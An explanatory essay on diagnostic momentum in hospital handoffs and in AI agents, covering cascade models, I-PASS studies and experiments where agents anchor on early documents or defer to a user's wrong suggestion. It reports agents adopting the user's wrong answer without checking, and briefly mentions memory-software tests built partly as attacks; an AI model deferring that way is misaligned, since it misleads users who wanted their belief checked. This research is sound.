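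A diagnosis that survives a check is more likely to be right. Suppose the original diagnosis had a 70% chance of being correct and that clinicians never overturn a correct one. If it survives four full-strength checks, that chance rises to 91%, because the checks would have caught most wrong diagnoses. If it survives four weakening checks, the chance rises only to 81%, and if nobody checks, it stays at 70%. A doctor who sees that four colleagues accepted a diagnosis therefore needs to know how hard they looked. Someone who assumes the checks were full-strength when they were weakening will be ten percentage points too confident.

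### Why sensible people can follow a wrong majority

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

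That person goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows the slight initial preference and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A with either tip. He is therefore in the position she was in and also goes to A, as does everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

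In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe informational cascades, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. To apply their model to medicine, suppose two diseases are equally likely and each doctor in a long line finds an independent clue that points to the right disease 75% of the time. The doctors can see their colleagues' diagnoses but not the clues behind them.

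The first doctor follows their own clue. If the second doctor's clue agrees with the first diagnosis, they repeat it, and if it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. Once the first two diagnoses match, the third doctor should accept them even if their own clue disagrees, because two diagnoses outweigh one clue. The fourth doctor then can't infer the third doctor's clue from the third diagnosis, so they face the same choice as the third doctor did.

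Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that such a line settles on the right answer 81% of the time, only slightly better than the 75% for a doctor working alone. If the doctors could see each other's clues, the majority of just 15 clues would be right about 98% of the time. The order of the clues also matters, because when the first two are wrong, a hundred correct clues can follow without changing anyone's diagnosis.

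A cascade is easy to break because everyone in it knows how little evidence it rests on. A new public finding may be enough to make people use their own clues again, even if it is slightly less reliable than one doctor's clue. In the same example, an average of one public finding per 1,000 decisions, as reliable as a private clue, raises the chance of a correct outcome from 81% to 86%. An average of ten raises it to 98%. A later doctor with better evidence can also break the cascade. The 1992 paper suggests not telling a doctor who gives a second opinion what the first one was, and Banerjee finds that a group can do better if its first few members choose without seeing each other's choices.

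Stating a probability helps too. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later work, that cascades generally don't form when people's choices respond to every small change in their beliefs, because each choice then reveals the evidence behind it. Similarly, a doctor who writes "70% chance of heart failure" instead of "heart failure" tells the next reader how sure they were.

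However, adding a single "unsure" option can make people pass on less information. In one of the review's examples, each person has a clue that is 70% reliable and chooses yes, no or a midpoint, and the penalty for an error grows faster than its size. The first person picks the midpoint whatever their clue, so the next person learns nothing from that choice. A hospital form with one box for "uncertain" could fail in the same way.

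These models explain how a wrong diagnosis can persist, but not why it would look more certain. In the example with 75% clues, a doctor who sees two matching diagnoses should be 81% sure they are right, and no surer after seeing ten, because the last eight add no information. Someone who mistook all ten for independent judgements would put the odds at 59,049 to 1 in the diagnosis's favour. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational herds can be wrong often only if their members remain unsure. Growing certainty therefore needs another cause, such as double counting or the loss of doubts from the notes.

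### Do people really count evidence twice?

Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016) tested a medical version of the cascade in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*. They asked 40 students, who were not physicians, to play a junior doctor choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. Each scenario gave one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses from the patient's record. The symptom pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time, and the students were told that each earlier doctor, working alone, was also right two-thirds of the time.

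When the earlier diagnoses outweighed the symptom, the students followed them in 82% of decisions, which was the right choice under the theory. But they also gave weight to rank, although they knew that the medical director was no more accurate than the junior doctors. When the evidence was evenly balanced and only junior doctors had made the earlier diagnoses, students went against their own symptom 43% of the time. This rose to about 62% when the director had contradicted the symptom. A single diagnosis from the director could therefore start a cascade that would otherwise need two diagnoses.

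The students' confidence also grew with repetition. When their own symptom disagreed with the record, their average confidence in their answer was 60% after two matching diagnoses from junior doctors and 66% after three. In theory, the third diagnosis added no evidence and the right figure was 67% in both cases, so repetition made the students more confident but not overconfident. These two averages come from a small sample, so they are weak evidence of double counting.

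Other experiments suggest that people often listen to each other too little. Schöbel and colleagues ran a second version with coloured balls in place of symptoms, in which students gave their own information more weight than other people's choices. They cite a meta-analysis by Weizsäcker that found this is common. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues asked participants to state their beliefs one after another. The results fitted a model of overconfidence in one's own information and did not fit double counting.

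Eyster and Rabin argue that a person can make both errors at once, giving colleagues too little weight overall but still counting the earliest colleague's evidence too heavily compared with later evidence. But the laboratory results don't establish that double counting is the usual cause of momentum. Rank may matter more in a hospital than in a game with coloured balls, and none of these participants had to face a colleague's reaction.

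### How well do the models fit a hospital?

The cascade models fit best when people can see a decision but not the reasons for it. The 2021 review gives the example of patients who refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. The 1992 paper applies the idea to tonsillectomy, which in the late 1960s and 1970s was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Doctors copying their local colleagues could have produced this difference, but the example is about a habit spreading across many patients rather than a diagnosis passed along with one patient.

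In a handoff, as in the models, the conclusion is usually easier to see than the reasoning. But the chart also contains evidence, and a doctor who doubts the diagnosis can open the X-ray or examine the patient again, which should make cascades less common. However, clinicians who read the same X-ray do not have independent clues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the models assume. The models also give everyone a clue automatically, whereas a doctor has to spend time looking for one. Banerjee expects herding to be worse when clues take time to find, because people would rely on the work of others.

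The models also predict that modest new evidence should often break a cascade. In the case of the elderly woman, the senior radiologist's report of faint opacities did not change the attending physician's mind. This fits inflated confidence better than a rational cascade, although the attending physician may simply have judged the opacities to be weak evidence. The order in which the doctors saw her should also have helped. The ancient Jewish high court had its judges vote in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not defer to senior ones, and hospitals often have a similar order because a resident sees the patient first. But a senior doctor who arrives later needs better evidence, not just seniority, to break a cascade.

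People sometimes correct a cascade as more of them join it. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, volunteers chose unfamiliar songs to download after seeing how often earlier volunteers had downloaded each one. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices were closer than early ones to the choices of people who hadn't seen the counts. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Copies of each model took turns choosing songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding whether to recommend them. Each copy could see how many recommendations each song already had.

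The counts shifted every model's recommendations away from what its copies chose independently, and the models did not reliably correct themselves. More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human volunteers when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The comparison with humans is only approximate, because the volunteers had listened to different songs and downloaded them. There is also no correct choice of song, and vote counts contain much less information than a colleague's notes, so an agent that inherits a written diagnosis could behave quite differently.

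## Do AI agents hold on to early hypotheses in the same way?

Some AI agents hold on strongly to early hypotheses, while others given the same task show no sign of it. In the most detailed test so far, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gave ten language models questions to answer with a search tool and varied what the models saw first.

A program invented the people and events in the questions, so no model could answer from memory and the researchers knew which documents were misleading. Each of the 1,000 invented worlds contained 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. An agent could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short extracts, or open one document in full. It had to answer after a fixed number of these actions. As in the Basel trial, only the introduction to the case changed.

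### The first document on the page

In one experiment, Xiao and Yu tested a simple form of anchoring. A typical question was who directed the "Stellenbrook Symposium" in 2003. The first search always returned one document that named the right person, one that named a wrong person and one that was irrelevant. They changed only whether the right or the misleading document came first.

Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). For the tenth, Anthropic's Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the rate rose or fell. The effect on GLM-5 was small partly because it declined to choose between the two names in 89% of trials.

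When the agents received all the relevant documents in full at the start, their order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. Order may have mattered more when agents had to search because they saw less evidence, rather than because searching makes them cling to whatever they find first. Each world contained three documents that supported the right answer and two that supported the wrong one, so an agent with all five could see a majority. An agent that had to search was allowed only three actions. If it searched once and opened both documents, it ended with one source on each side and little except their order to help it choose between them. Favouring the first name in that position is arbitrary, but it is a less serious fault than refusing to give up a belief.

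Some models did make errors because they hadn't opened the right document. In the trials where the misleading document came first, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5, however, gave the wrong name in 66% of 181 trials even after opening the right document.

### Carrying on down a dead end

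Xiao and Yu also tested whether earlier work on a wrong lead keeps an agent from changing direction. One question asked which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Four documents led to the answer through the curator's delegation and biography. Another trail led through the event's organising committee to a different organisation and never connected to the answer. Some agents started with ten searches along this dead end already in their history, as if they had made them, while others started with ten irrelevant searches of about the same length. The researchers recorded whether the agent ever made a search that returned mostly documents from the trail that led to the answer.

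Without any history, all nine models in this comparison made such a switch every time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches but in only 23.5% after the dead end, so length accounts for 13 points of its 76.5-point drop and the dead end for the other 63.5. In seven other models, the dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points and length had no effect. MiniMax M2.5, which was easily misled by the order of documents, was unaffected. Most agents usually abandoned the wrong lead, and even GLM-5, the second most affected, switched in about 83% of trials.

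A history written by researchers may not affect an agent in the same way as work it has done itself. In an exploratory version, the agents ran their own searches, but Xiao and Yu rigged the first five pages of results to favour the dead end. Among agents that continued to a sixth search, every model except Haiku 4.5 switched more than three-quarters of the time. But many agents answered before the sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 trials, which looks more like premature closure than persistence.

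Diagnostic momentum concerns labels that come from other people, so it matters whether an agent treats another's work differently from its own. To test this, the researchers gave agents identical notes on the dead end, described either as the agent's own earlier work or as a previous assistant's. No model showed a detectable difference in how often it switched. For eight of the ten models, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next had the largest estimated difference, switching 8 points less often after another assistant's notes, but chance could explain this.

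If this result holds more widely, telling a fresh agent that someone else did the earlier work will not make it more sceptical or more deferential. Agents may differ in this from the students in Schöbel's experiment, who gave extra weight to a medical director. However, the notes listed only searches and the documents they had found, with no conclusion, so the test does not show how an agent treats a firmly worded diagnosis from a colleague.

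### A wrong suggestion from the user

The closest parallel to the Basel trial came from questions about who wrote an invented work. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, and three later records named someone else. In one version, the user said they believed the wrong author had written it but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent had eight actions to do so.

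This suggestion reduced accuracy by 43.5 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42 points in its GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next lost 34 points, and Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost between 15 and 22. Three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 because of missing responses.

To see where the agents failed, they recorded whether each agent found any counter-evidence (evidence against its current hypothesis), whether it opened that evidence, and what it answered afterwards. The table shows one model for each kind of failure and one that resisted the suggestion. In each pair of percentages, the first is for trials without a suggestion and the second is for trials with a wrong suggestion.

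| Model | Accuracy lost | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

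Luna mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, like the misled students in Basel. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its searches when the user suggested it and 14% when the user did not, and a keyword search for a name tends to return documents that contain that name. Luna may have missed the counter-evidence simply because it copied the user's words into the search box, not because it preferred evidence that agreed with them. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but did not open it. GLM-5 opened it almost as often as it did without the suggestion, but still gave the suggested answer in a quarter of the trials where it had opened it. More searching may not help a model that fails in this way. An instruction to seek counter-evidence helped several models but made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate.

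An agent that follows a user's suggestion may be deferring to the user rather than holding on to the hypothesis. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two. They also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This did not detectably lower any model's accuracy and raised GLM-5's by 9.5 points, which makes deference look like the better explanation. But the models had no basis for guessing about an invented author, so they may have had little confidence in their guesses.

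Deference can also be useful. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the user suggested the right author and fell by 43.5 points when the suggestion was wrong, so suggestions would improve its accuracy overall if users were right more than about 59% of the time. If they were right 90% of the time, like the emergency doctors in the Swiss studies, the net gain would be about 23 points. This would help users who wanted the answer, but not those who wanted to check their own, because Luna rarely found the evidence that could have shown the suggestion was wrong.

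All these effects come from experiments with tiny documents and at most 12 actions. An agent that debugs software may read thousands of lines over hundreds of steps, so it has more chances to find contrary evidence but also more accumulated text to build on. The experiments cannot show which would matter more.

### Hypotheses that agents form themselves

In ordinary use, an agent often starts from its own guess, and the evidence conflicts on whether it holds on to that guess. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents had to work out simple equations with several variables by experimenting. Without guidance, they tended to commit early to their first hypothesis, then treated new results as support for it or added to it without considering other relationships. Like people learning to experiment, they also often changed several variables at once, so they could not tell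 which one had caused a result.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models repeatedly proposed batches of experiments to find the best combination of conditions, such as a temperature and a chemical ingredient. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs from the experiments it chose and from its written reasoning, which a second model converted into probabilities.

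They then used a statistical test for entrenchment. If a reasoner uses evidence well, its current belief should not predict which way that belief will change next, because it should already have made any change it could foresee. If strong beliefs tend to grow stronger whatever the results, the reasoner is entrenched. The models' beliefs moved most after the first batch, when data replaced most of what they had assumed, and later changes were better calibrated. The researchers concluded that the models were not entrenched in their prior beliefs.

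Differences in how the agents received evidence may explain part of the disagreement. In the biochemical experiments, the model received measurements after each batch, whether or not they fit its expectations. Xiao and Yu's agents saw counter-evidence only if they searched for it. But access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the inquiry agents also received results that could have corrected them. The clarity of the feedback and differences between the models may also matter.

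Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, studied a case in which an early choice cuts off later evidence. An agent had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partner agents. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the delegating agent saw only the results of its own past choices, so it could not learn that it had misjudged a partner it no longer used. Across 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and use it almost exclusively, and in many runs that partner was the worse one.

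Preferring the wrong partner did little harm in this experiment, since always using the worse one loses an average of five correct answers in 50. An early preference for the wrong partner is also not a serious mistake, because it takes many trials to distinguish 60% from 50%. But the agents should have kept testing that preference while the evidence was still weak.

### Do earlier mistakes lead to new ones?

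An agent's earlier mistakes may lead to more mistakes even when it has no hypothesis to defend. Long tasks would fail more often than short ones even without this effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the error rate at each step also rises because the model can see its past errors.

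The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen proportion of errors.

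Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as the proportion of past errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories much better when those histories were correct, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100. But larger models still became less accurate when their history was full of mistakes. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so past errors make further errors more likely.

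Reasoning models seemed to solve the problem. When versions of Qwen3 worked through each turn before answering, their accuracy remained stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers even when the preceding text was wrong. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer to past answers. If that explains the result, the models may have avoided the problem only because the task never required them to reread their old work.

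Later evidence suggests that reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier errors in its context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with failed attempts at the same problem in the context. The models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed ones. The effect was strongest in smaller open models and weaker in the most capable models. Telling a model that the earlier attempt was incorrect did not generally remove the bias. The newer test may have found an effect because its contexts contained whole lines of faulty reasoning, whereas Sinha's contained only wrong totals. A hypothesis that stays in an agent's notes is more like the contexts in the newer test.

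The obvious response, deleting the failed attempt, can remove information the agent needs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, points out that clearing the context discards the explanation of the failure. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that tests like Sinha's had no external environment in which a mistake could have lasting effects. When a mistake does have such effects, deleting it from the record also removes the agent's reason to look for them.

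Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run to see whether recovering from one helps with the next. Agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. These rates count against the idea that one mistake usually starts an unstoppable chain. They don't prove that the first recovery helped with the second, since some types of error are easier to fix. An agent that recovers from one error can also still fail the task if other errors remain.

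### Can researchers see an agent settle too early?

If a model shows signs of committing to an answer before it gives one, a developer could catch the commitment in time. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for such signs in models that reason in writing. They cut off each piece of reasoning at intervals of 10% of its length and asked the model to answer immediately. If these forced answers matched the final answer from the beginning, the model had apparently settled on it before reasoning. The reasoning had probably helped to produce the final answer if the forced answers matched it only towards the end.

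A second model then searched the reasoning for logical flaws. On a test of common-sense questions, answers with early confidence contained an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for those where confidence grew gradually. The difference was proportionally smaller on law school admission questions (5.84 against 4.36) and slight on graduate-level science (2.78 against 2.50) and multi-step stories (1.14 against 1.05). Among correct common-sense answers, 12.5% of the early-confidence group had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other group, using a slightly different cut-off for early confidence. The difference therefore can't be explained only by wrong answers having worse reasoning.

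The flaw counts depend on the second model's judgement, and one of the paper's examples is doubtful. The question was which idea a man would dislike. The tested model reasoned that he would probably like option D, then answered A. Gai and colleagues count this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, but rejecting an option the man would like seems consistent with the question. The overall pattern was the same when a different model judged the flaws, though both judges could make the same kind of mistake.

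Gai and colleagues also trained small models to let their confidence grow gradually. This raised accuracy on a hard arithmetic puzzle by 42 percentage points compared with ordinary training, so the tendency to commit early comes at least partly from training. But these models worked on self-contained problems and received no new evidence as they worked. Being confident from the start is also not a fault when the answer is easy.

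Mehta and Datta tried a different signal for agents in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, ten times on each of 100 questions that it could research with a search tool. For each question, they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text, across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the hidden states were similar, the runs also tended to be similar in length. The correlation was modest (−0.35 between similarity and variation in length), but it recurred in two other models.

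Much of this happens because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and behave alike. Mehta and Datta found that similarity between the retrieved texts predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did. Once they accounted for that similarity, the hidden states did not detectably improve the prediction. On hard questions, they found no correlation.

The signal also could not distinguish justified conclusions from mistaken ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for questions on which it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could explain. Adding an instruction to commit to a strategy made runs 28% less variable than adding filler text of the same length, but no more accurate. Agreement between runs did not indicate correctness either, since the model failed 23 of the questions in every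 run. The study recorded no case of an agent rejecting a correction, so even the stable wrong answers may reflect missing knowledge or poor search results.

### How much long-run failure does this explain?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to count the causes of failure on long tasks. Its results suggest that accumulated error is very rare, but its categories probably miss most of it. The study used HORIZON, a new set of tasks that become longer in controlled steps, to test GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, two models from 2025, though some of the paper's captions name older models. The tasks involved websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot. A language model assigned each of 1,995 failed runs to one of seven causes.

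Planning errors were the most common cause of failure in every type of task, from 37% of failures in operating-system tasks to 95% in robot tasks. Limited memory, where the agent lost information it had already seen, accounted for 15% of failures in operating-system tasks and 6% on websites. The category closest to diagnostic momentum is "history error accumulation", in which later steps build on an early mistake as if it were correct. It accounted for 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks, or about one run out of 1,282, and none in the other types of task.

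That figure almost certainly underestimates how often early errors persist. Each label records the immediate cause at the point where a run went wrong, so if an agent misdiagnoses a fault and then plans the wrong repair, the label would probably be "planning error". Wang and colleagues observe that planning errors often arise early and spread through later actions. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. The paper illustrates both history error accumulation and limited memory with an agent that finds the total of a cancelled order and then leaves the page without reporting it. The language model's labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 runs, but a sample that small probably contained no cases of such a rare category.

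Sinha and colleagues looked specifically for self-conditioning in failed runs from three other sets of agent tasks, and got much higher figures. They estimated that about 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on the three sets resembled it. Their criteria were broad, though, and included agents that repeated a mistake or misjudged their progress. An agent may repeat an action because having done it before makes it more likely to do so again, or because it has no better idea. Repeated misses in radiology are hard to interpret for the same reason.

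Neither study reran the failed tasks without the early error, so neither shows how many failures removing it would have prevented. In Wang's results, limited memory caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures, compared with 2% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. For a model like GPT-5-mini, a shorter record might reduce the influence of an early mistake but could also remove a fact or instruction that the agent still needs.

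## Can a better handoff keep doubt alive?

At every shift change, hospitals face the same trade-off over how much of the record to pass on. The incoming doctor cannot absorb everything the outgoing doctor knows, so whether a diagnosis stays open to correction depends on what the outgoing doctor includes in a few sentences.

*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* shows how much those sentences can leave out. In one version of a handoff, the emergency doctor tells the ward to "admit under medicine for fever". In a better version, the doctor says the patient has a fever and low blood pressure, probably from sepsis caused by a urinary infection, but dengue is still possible. The doctor also lists the treatment so far and the pending blood tests, and asks the ward to reassess the patient within an hour.

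Suppose that by the next morning the better version has shrunk to "urinary sepsis". The ward doctor can't tell how confident the emergency doctor was or what evidence supported the diagnosis. They don't know that dengue was still possible, that pending blood cultures might settle the question, or which changes in the patient should prompt a new plan. Treatment can also hide evidence. A patient who arrived in shock may reach the ward with normal blood pressure after receiving fluids, and will look less ill than they are unless somebody passes on the first reading.

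A handoff can also leave out the diagnoses that doctors have already rejected. If nobody records that a scan ruled out a lung clot, the next team may repeat the scan. If someone writes "clot excluded" without explaining how, the team can't judge whether the reason still holds when the patient gets worse.

A handoff should explain why a pending test was ordered and what to do about the result. The review contrasts "CT abdomen pending" with a note that the scan is meant to rule out a blocked, infected kidney and that the ward should call a urologist if the scan shows one. It also recommends naming the person who will act on the result. Someone with that job might have found the elderly woman's echocardiogram before the fourth day.

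An emergency physician in India wrote this narrative review without searching the literature exhaustively or formally assessing the quality of the studies. The tables of safer wording are the physician's own suggestions about what to pass on. They are sensible, but they are not evidence that passing it on prevents errors.

Even a thorough note can omit something nobody thought worth writing down. In the migraine case from Frye and colleagues, the patient had been fully alert before the shift change, but the incoming doctor examined her without the outgoing one, who might have noticed that she had become drowsy. Her family eventually pointed out that she was answering questions about her own history incorrectly. Frye and colleagues recommend a protocol from the American College of Emergency Physicians in which both doctors visit the bedside together. They think it might have revealed the change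 sooner, but it might not have, because her medication was at first a plausible reason for the drowsiness.

### What did I-PASS improve?

The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The outgoing doctor covers the first four, including what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points so that both can catch misunderstandings.

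Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine training hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then recorded errors again during the same six months a year later. Besides the checklist, the programme included workshops, role play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Research nurses looked for possible errors in medical records, incident reports and staff surveys. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

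Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions, while harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

In the study, incorrect, delayed or missed diagnoses fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, a drop of about 36% that accounts for roughly a fifth of the overall reduction in errors. This is encouraging, although the breakdown by type of error was exploratory. The study also did not measure diagnostic accuracy, because nobody independently established the correct diagnosis for every patient. If a wrong diagnosis passed through several handoffs unnoticed, the error might not have appeared in the records that the nurses searched, and the study would have missed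 the cases where momentum was strongest.

The researchers also did not check whether doctors passed on their doubts. They scored written handoffs for nine items: illness severity, a patient summary, a to-do list, contingency plans, allergies, resuscitation status, medicines, and dated test results and vital signs. A doctor could include all nine and still present a guess as a fact. The contingency plan comes closest to preserving doubt, because a doctor who writes "if she doesn't improve on the diuretic, reconsider heart failure" tells the next doctor what would count against the diagnosis. A doctor who writes only "if her oxygen falls, call intensive care" prepares the next doctor for an emergency but doesn't prompt them to question its cause.

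The study had no comparison group during the same period, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, and the two physicians who classified incidents agreed only moderately. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital had an unusually large drop, from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the combined reduction would be about 17%, calculated from the published counts. I-PASS probably reduced errors, but the effect at other hospitals could be smaller than reported.

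Later studies give stronger evidence that handoffs improve than that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handoffs and found that eight of nine targeted items improved and were still better after 18 months. Readmissions did not change significantly, though many readmissions have nothing to do with a handoff. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites more positive results from a range of settings, including lasting improvements in safety, but says it is less clear whether experienced physicians keep using the method.

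The habit is generally hard to keep up. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies this as the most evident weakness of I-PASS and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic template raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Most I-PASS studies examined handoffs within one unit, so there is less direct evidence for transfers between departments, where diagnostic momentum is a particular concern.

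### Labelling a diagnosis as uncertain

A hospital can address doubt more directly by recording which patients have an uncertain diagnosis. Staff at Cincinnati Children's Hospital developed a way to identify these patients on a ward and discuss them with the whole care team. They use the label "uncertain diagnosis" when a child is likely to have a different diagnosis that would change the treatment. This is more useful than a general admission of doubt because it excludes cases where the doctors are unsure but would treat the child the same way regardless.

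AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of 200 children with this label. Of these, 45% had stomach or bowel symptoms, only ten (5%) needed a rapid response team, which is called when a patient suddenly gets worse, and only seven (3.5%) went to intensive care. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the label identified children at higher risk or helped doctors correct a diagnosis.

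A larger study suggests that doctors' doubts are worth passing on. Among 882 children admitted to four intensive care units, 228 (26%) had an uncertain diagnosis at admission, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Diagnostic uncertainty among critically ill children admitted to the PICU* (2025). These children had more diagnostic errors in their first seven days, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study. A handoff that omits the doubt therefore omits a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong. But these children were also more severely ill and had less typical symptoms, which could explain both the doubt and the errors. Researchers identified the uncertainty from medical records, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if staff had labelled it at the time.

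Families could help keep a diagnosis open to question, as the relatives in the migraine case did when they noticed the patient was confused. But clinicians do not reliably tell families when a diagnosis is uncertain. For *Improving communication of diagnostic uncertainty to families of hospitalized children*, Young, Kane and colleagues interviewed clinicians and caregivers about the obstacles to communicating uncertainty and what might help. Such interviews can improve how doctors explain an uncertain diagnosis, but a hospital would still have to test whether better explanations lead to earlier corrections.

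### What do language models leave out?

When an AI agent compacts its context, writes a progress note, saves something to memory or reports to a lead agent, a language model selects what to keep and may drop the qualifications.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often left out details that limited a study's conclusions, which is like turning "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug works". In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but even the newest tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date. A summary for the public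 also has a different purpose from a note that an agent writes to continue its own work.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested software that agents use as memory. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract facts from a conversation and store them. Kwon gave them a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, phrased in five ways. Both products stored every version as a confident statement that Alice was an administrator. A simpler system that stored the original words kept the tentative wording. Kwon also tried four extraction models in mem0, and each removed the doubt from at least four of the five phrasings.

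Kwon designed some of these tests as attacks, but the problem also arose without an attacker. In another test, an early conversation mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and she later lost that status in a session that the memory software did not process. Both products still listed her as an administrator, with no sign that the record might be out of date. An agent deciding on access requests then wrongly approved 69% of them with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation itself included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent made no wrong approvals. Each condition had only 16 requests, and the agent had no other source to consult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

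Repeated summaries could make the loss worse, because a model given only the last summary can't restore a "probably" that an earlier one dropped. If, for illustration, each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping the word, the word would survive seven compactions only 48% of the time. Kwon's experiments involved memory software rather than compaction, and a prompt for standalone facts may remove more doubt than a prompt for a summary of work in progress.

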